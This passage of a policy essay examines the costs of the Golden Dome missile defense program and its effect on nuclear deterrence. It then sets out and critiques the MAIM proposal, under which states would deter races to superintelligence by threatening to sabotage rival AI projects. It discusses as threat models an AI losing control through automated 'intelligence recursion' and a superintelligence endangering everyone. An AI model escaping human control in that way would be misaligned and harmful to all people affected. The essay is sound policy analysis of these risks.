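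By the reasoning of the 1960s, protecting leaders is closer to defending weapons than to defending cities, because it preserves a country's ability to order retaliation. Trump's full order would weaken Russia's and China's ability to retaliate by protecting American cities from them. Russian and Chinese planners cannot be sure that the program will stop at its first stage, just as McNamara could not be sure that Sentinel would stay thin.

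Guetlein estimates the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system that fully met the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods and amounts of protection, so they do not directly contradict each other. Winter-Levy cited a higher figure, about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

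The CBO also estimated that building and launching the space interceptors alone could cost more than $700 billion, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. Guetlein has said he would drop the interceptors if they proved too expensive. Analysts quoted in Albon's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) expected most of the cost to come from the interceptors themselves. The large fall in interceptor prices that Pimpale predicts would therefore make the program considerably cheaper.

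In late 2026 the program was still far from a working shield. Congress had approved about $22.9 billion by April, an eighth of Guetlein's estimate. Nearly all of the Pentagon's request for 2027, about $17.5 billion, depended on a separate budget bill that Congress might not pass. In August, Guetlein appealed for money (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). Later that month, he said the program had committed 90 percent of its current funding (Aerospace America, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, 2026). In November his deputy said work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). Democrats, who have questioned the cost of and need for the space interceptors, were due to take control of Congress in January.

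The Space Force had awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop prototype space interceptors. In November, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut several companies from parts of the competition after early tests. SpaceX was dropped from the contest to write control software for the armed satellites but remained in the one for hardware. Firefly, one of the two companies whose accounts Pimpale used, was dropped from the work on firing interceptors from spacecraft.

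AI's documented role is small. The program depends heavily on software to connect sensors and interceptors, but there are no public reports of AI designing an interceptor or making one cheaper. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help predict a missile's path, tell warheads from decoys, and develop lighter interceptors. But engineers would need reliable data on Russian and Chinese decoys to recognize them, and both countries have strong reasons to hide or falsify that data. Bell's engineers had a similar problem with Soviet warheads in the 1960s.

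Russia has repeatedly said that Golden Dome undermines strategic stability, according to *Bloomberg*, a Russian news report from Аргументы и факты. In May 2025, Russia and China called the project deeply destabilizing in a joint statement, and China's Foreign Ministry urged the United States to abandon it. These objections don't show that Golden Dome has changed what either country builds, and China's new silos and Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone both came before it.

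### Acting on a forecast

Pimpale and his critics agree most about what could happen before any of these systems works. Pimpale expects governments that fear for their deterrent to expand their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions, and rely more on launching missiles as soon as they detect an attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the countermeasures that preserve deterrence could themselves start an arms race and cause accidents, for example if crews drive mobile launchers faster. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), which summarizes an earlier analysis by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, adds that countries worried about AI attacks on their command systems may remove steps from their launch procedures.

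Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the risks countries take in bringing AI into nuclear operations depend on both AI's actual progress and what they believe about that progress. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an AI system able to locate submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

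In the 1960s, the United States chose to put many warheads on its missiles, partly to overcome Soviet interceptors that were never built. Its planners had to decide years ahead, and a country that fears an AI breakthrough would have the same difficulty.

Some responses to this fear are much safer than others. More submarines, better decoys and protected command posts give neither side a reason to shoot first. A government can adopt a policy of launching on warning in days, while a submarine takes years to build, but the policy makes a false alarm more dangerous. Suppose it raises the chance of a mistaken launch from one in a thousand each year to one in a hundred. Over ten years, the risk goes from about 1 percent to almost 10 percent, whether or not the rival's AI ever works as feared.

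Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because the governments have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to it. The promise also does little to prevent rushed decisions, since a government can keep it even if a frightened official has only five minutes to decide.

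Pimpale writes that a lagging country could also sabotage the leader's AI projects or seek a treaty. He doubts that the leader would sign a treaty that helped only its rival. The ABM Treaty of 1972 is a partial counterexample. The United States gave up most missile defense even though it was probably ahead in radars and computers, but it got a limit on Soviet missile launchers in the same negotiations. A country that led in AI might also accept a treaty if it got something it wanted in return.

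### Evidence to look for

Interceptor prices would be the most direct test of Pimpale's argument. If AI only made design cheaper, the cost of a finished, tested interceptor might fall by half or two-thirds, as in the launch companies' accounts. A tenfold fall would suggest that AI was also reducing the cost of parts, testing and production. Analysts would have to compare interceptors with similar performance, include the cost of failed tests, and check whether missiles and decoys had also become cheaper. The ratio of defensive to offensive costs changes only if one side's costs fall by a larger proportion than the other's.

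Missile tests could also provide evidence if one team designed decoys and another had to recognize them without having seen them. Repeated success against large groups of unfamiliar decoys would weaken the case that AI cannot overcome countermeasures. Intercepting one expected target would add little, since Nike-Zeus did that in 1962.

Evidence about submarines would be harder to get, because a navy would keep secret both an ability to track every foreign submarine and any known vulnerability in its own. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that governments bring AI and nuclear experts together to search their own nuclear systems for weaknesses. A country can test whether its own people can find its submarines, and fix any weaknesses they expose, before it knows how capable a rival's AI will become.

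## Can the threat of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

A country that fears losing its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI could try to stop the AI project instead of building more missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seeks sole control of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If every state expects such sabotage, none should seek sole control. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

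### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival can control it. With control, the rival could develop new weapons, and perhaps defenses against nuclear retaliation, faster than anyone could counter them. If the rival lost control, the superintelligence could endanger everyone.

A lead of a few months would not normally justify a confrontation, but it could if the leading country began an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Suppose the leader starts seven months before its rival, and automated research is ten times as fast as research today. By the time the rival starts, the leader has done nearly six years' worth of research at today's speed.

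The threatened state would respond in steps, beginning by spying on the project. If it didn't like what it found, it could secretly interfere with the training of AI models, then attack the project's computers openly, then bomb data centers or their power supply. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. At each step the leading state could stop, negotiate or accept inspections.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states can already carry out threats of sabotage. The biggest AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are hard to hide, most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

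The proposal treats mutual sabotage as likely and suggests how states could make it less dangerous. They would tell one another which activities would provoke which response. They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that answers customers' questions, first through espionage and later through inspections.

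### Stopping a project before it succeeds

MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, whereas assured destruction is deterrence by punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program, which were meant to prevent Iran from building a bomb.

| | Assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
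| When the response must come | Any time after the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's cities | Each side's AI projects |
| What must survive | Forces that can retaliate | The ability to sabotage |

When the evidence is unclear, a leader relying on sabotage has less time to wait than one relying on nuclear retaliation. A US president who doubted a radar warning in 1967 could ignore it because the Polaris submarines could still retaliate the next day. A leader who doubts a report about a rival's AI cannot count on acting later, because a state with superintelligence may be able to block sabotage.

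*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses a similar contrast mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth the risk only if the value of winning exceeds

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's power to retaliate, D the cost of suffering retaliation, and I the cost of the attack itself. Put D at 1,000 and I at 10. If the strike is 90 percent likely to succeed, winning must be worth at least 122. If it is 10 percent likely to succeed, winning must be worth 9,100. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make it sensible to wait.

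In the paper's model of an AI race, the country that finishes second has no way to retaliate and gets almost nothing. It also suffers the full disaster if the winner loses control of its AI. Both countries therefore have a reason to rush. A reliable threat of sabotage could remove the reason to rush toward superintelligence, because nobody would expect to reach it. But if a state doubted that its sabotage would keep working for much longer, it would have a reason to use it early.

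The state under threat may also attack first. Jason Ross Arnold explains why in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). If a state's leaders believe a rival thinks their state is close to superintelligence, they will expect an attack and, like Wohlstetter's gunfighters, may strike first to prevent it.

Sabotage is also less certain to work than nuclear retaliation. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists seven features that made assured destruction reliable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time to respond and easy to trace to its source. The victim's weapons would survive the attack and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides know all this. Wildeford and Delaney say MAIM clearly lacks four of these features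 and may lack the other three. For example, an AI project has no single moment like a missile launch, and a victim might never learn who attacked its computers.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging sabotage by the standards of retaliation. A state can ruin a training run anonymously, and the prospect of ruin may be enough to discourage the project. This addresses the objection about tracing attacks, but it weakens their claim that early, mild sabotage would warn a rival that it has gone too far. An anonymous attack is a poor warning because the victim doesn't know whose demands to meet.

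### Should data centers be hard to attack?

Hardening a missile silo strengthens a threat of retaliation because it protects the weapon that would be used to retaliate, whereas hardening or hiding a data center weakens a threat of sabotage because it protects the target. If states come to depend on sabotage for their safety, protecting data centers becomes offensive in Jervis's sense, as protecting cities was under nuclear deterrence.

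Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this conclusion and compare it to the restraint on missile defense in the ABM Treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. They also doubt that hardening would work soon. The largest data centers produce so much heat that they would be hard to put underground, and the money and time spent on protection would slow the research. They think a state that hardened its projects anyway, while refusing to negotiate, would confirm its hostile intentions.

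That last inference is doubtful because a state that merely feared an attack would build the same bunkers, which is the security dilemma again. Refusing to talk doesn't show the state's motive either, since a frightened government may see inspectors as spies choosing targets.

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy. The United States could harden its AI projects, conceal their progress, and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without rules agreed between the two countries. It would also leave the United States a chance of winning the race.

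Others want to protect AI infrastructure without seeking dominance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts" the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation. He wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure while promising not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War, and recommends making the AI industry more resilient without trying to win the race or slow it.

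Dispersing AI development across many data centers makes sabotage harder for the same reason that destroying every submarine is hard. If an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of disabling each data center, its chance of disabling all of them is 35 percent if there are ten and about half of 1 percent if there are fifty. The attacker may need to disable only the few that are training the most dangerous model, but it has to know which ones they are.

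Mazarr's comparison with the Cold War is also imperfect. A missile that survives an attack can destroy a city in retaliation, but a data center that survives only lets its owner keep working. Protecting a data center discourages an attack by making it useless, and retaliating would require separate weapons. Mazarr does want the United States to keep a wide range of ways to retaliate.

Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree most about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, so that no single project would be worth a war. In that case, protecting projects removes a temptation to attack and does rivals little harm. But if one protected project could suddenly leave every other country behind, rivals would have no mild way to stop it.

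Protecting AI projects against only some kinds of attack might be worse than protecting them against all or none. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. A government could unintentionally create this situation by starting with the cheapest security measures.

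Governments also have ordinary reasons to protect data centers. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that federal agencies now rely on AI so much that an interruption in computing could disable vital national functions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centers use important components made in China, many of which could be compromised. A government is unlikely to leave these weaknesses unfixed just to preserve a rival's ability to sabotage it. It could protect the data centers that run public services and leave the research ones exposed, but the same chips can often do both jobs.

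### The conflict with preventing theft

The broader strategy that includes MAIM also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, which requires AI companies to guard their models' weights. But the controls that stop thieves, such as limits on who can enter the building and which machines connect to a network, also obstruct foreign spies and saboteurs.

Delaney argues in his later analysis that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want AI companies to reach security level 5, the standard meant to withstand the most capable governments. With weaker security, rivals could see what a project was doing and disrupt it by hacking, so they would have less reason to use missiles. He thinks those who prefer the race should want data centers hardened in advance.

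A compromise would be security that stops criminals but not the Chinese or American intelligence services. This is plausible today because governments have more money, patience and inside help than criminals, but it may become harder to maintain as AI makes skilled hacking cheap. The compromise also assumes a government that stole a model would keep it safe from everyone else.

Stealing a model's weights could reduce the pressure for sabotage. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM called such theft itself a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the leader's advantage. China would have less reason to attack an American project if it already had a copy of the model. But Delaney points out that China has fewer chips and might fall behind even with the same model.

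### Seeing a rival's progress

MAIM requires each state to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. Arnold thinks the proposal relies too much on counting chips, computing power and data centers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that owed much of its success to better algorithms. Arnold adds that progress may come in spurts, that many companies at many sites contribute to it, and that the spying needed to monitor a project can also help a rival steal it.

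Because of these difficulties, American analysts might recommend an attack when China is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service. Or they might overlook a new design and do nothing while China wins the race.

The first mistake could be common even if the analysts were good. Suppose they review 1,000 suspicious projects, of which only 10 are truly dangerous. They recognize 9 of the 10 but also raise an alarm over 5 percent of the 990 harmless ones, or about 50 projects. About five out of six alarms would be false. A state that responded to a false alarm with more spying would lose little, but a missile strike might start a war over a harmless project. Milder forms of sabotage therefore leave more room for error, as bombers did because a commander could recall them.

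*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how arms control inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Inspectors cannot use a comparable measurement to determine whether an AI system will be dangerous, but they could still monitor chips.

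Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They are right that secrecy makes states more fearful. But a policy of sabotage gives states a standing reason to act on mistaken fears. Hendrycks and Khoja also have to explain how the inspections would start.

David Abecassis raises this problem in *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. The proposal's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will force rivals to admit inspectors. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspectors to detect. It would have to make a different threat, such as attacking targets unrelated to AI, which the rival would probably regard as blackmail.

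### Where to draw the line

Even a state with perfect information would need to decide when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating the intelligence recursion as a red line, a threshold that provokes a response. They say a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors without human involvement would clearly justify disruption.

AI companies approach that line gradually. Suppose AI does 10 percent of the research at a leading company one year, then 40 percent, then 80 percent. No single increase looks like an act of aggression, and each makes the next easier. Deterrence theorists call this salami slicing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages have arguably begun, since AI systems already do much of the programming in AI development.

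Abecassis also thinks the line comes too late. A company could have thousands of AI systems writing ordinary software and reassign them to AI research. If the research then advanced within days or weeks, a foreign government might not notice in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion takes months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

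They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't defined "sufficiently", but nobody has used hacking to shut down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots, who are cautious near NATO countries even though they don't know exactly what would get them shot down.

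These examples show that a vague threat can work, but they involve events that people would recognize when they happened. A national blackout is obvious within minutes, but two governments could study the same AI company for a year and still disagree about whether a recursion had begun.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Foreign governments could monitor these activities far more easily than they could judge what a model can do. But an earlier line would delay useful AI and require more states to accept limits before they felt threatened. Hendrycks and Khoja think that inspections introduced under MAIM could eventually support such earlier lines.

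### When sabotage only delays

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a saboteur who ruins one version may destroy only the work done since the last good copy. Attacks on hardware can do more lasting damage, but they rarely damage all of it. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. He has also taken part in war games in which the United States and China kept sabotaging each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either.

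A threat that promises only delay may not deter a country that expects an enormous prize. George's inequality for deterrence by denial shows why. Let p now be the chance that sabotage defeats the project, and put the benefit of success at 100. If the country would lose only an investment worth 5, the threat deters it only when

5p > 100(1 − p)

so sabotage must be more than 95 percent likely to work. If the saboteur can also do another 50 worth of damage, 65 percent is enough. Abecassis therefore expects states to move from sabotaging AI projects toward threatening wider punishment, which would make the arrangement more dangerous.

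Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country threatened with sabotage might as well pursue its superintelligence project, because it would lose the project by giving it up, just as it would in an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined country would still have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking its rivals. Delay can also be enough for the saboteur. If the United States is seven months ahead of China, sabotage that delays it by seven months would erase its lead and prevent American dominance, though not superintelligence. But American leaders would have strong reason to sabotage China's work too, and if both countries kept working, the danger of losing control of the AI would remain.

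### From hacking to war

China might also fear American retaliation too much to attempt serious sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy, which allows for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat as evidence that vague red lines work. If that threat deters hackers from attacking the American power grid, it may also deter the sabotage of American data centers on which MAIM depends.

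Threats of missile strikes would be even less credible. Rehman and colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government watched the other's research for signs of danger and could attack because it misread them.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into a war more easily if both countries believed they were racing.

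Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics blame MAIM for a danger that superintelligence itself creates. In their view, states that feared for their survival would consider sabotage anyway, and agreed steps would give them alternatives to a sudden attack. They add that attitudes can change, since assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is a good argument if governments would attack without such a framework, but otherwise announcing a policy of sabotage would create a new danger.

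### What governments appear to expect

So far, American statements have mostly been about winning. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues quoted President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These don't sound like statements from a government that expects sabotage to make victory impossible. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is intent on racing to superintelligence yet.

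Mazarr also sees little sign that either government fears sudden defeat. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Abecassis asks why nobody has seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Covert sabotage might be hard to see, but it would do little to deter anyone who didn't know about it.

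Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will emerge, which he gets by multiplying three guesses. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Lowering each guess by ten percentage points gives a result of 15 percent, and raising each by ten gives 39 percent.

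Even then, the arrangement might not last long enough for anyone to develop superintelligence safely, because each country would worry that the other was continuing in secret. Delaney therefore recommends research on verification to both supporters and opponents of MAIM. Governments would need verification to enforce any agreement to limit AI, whether or not the threat of sabotage had led them to sign it.
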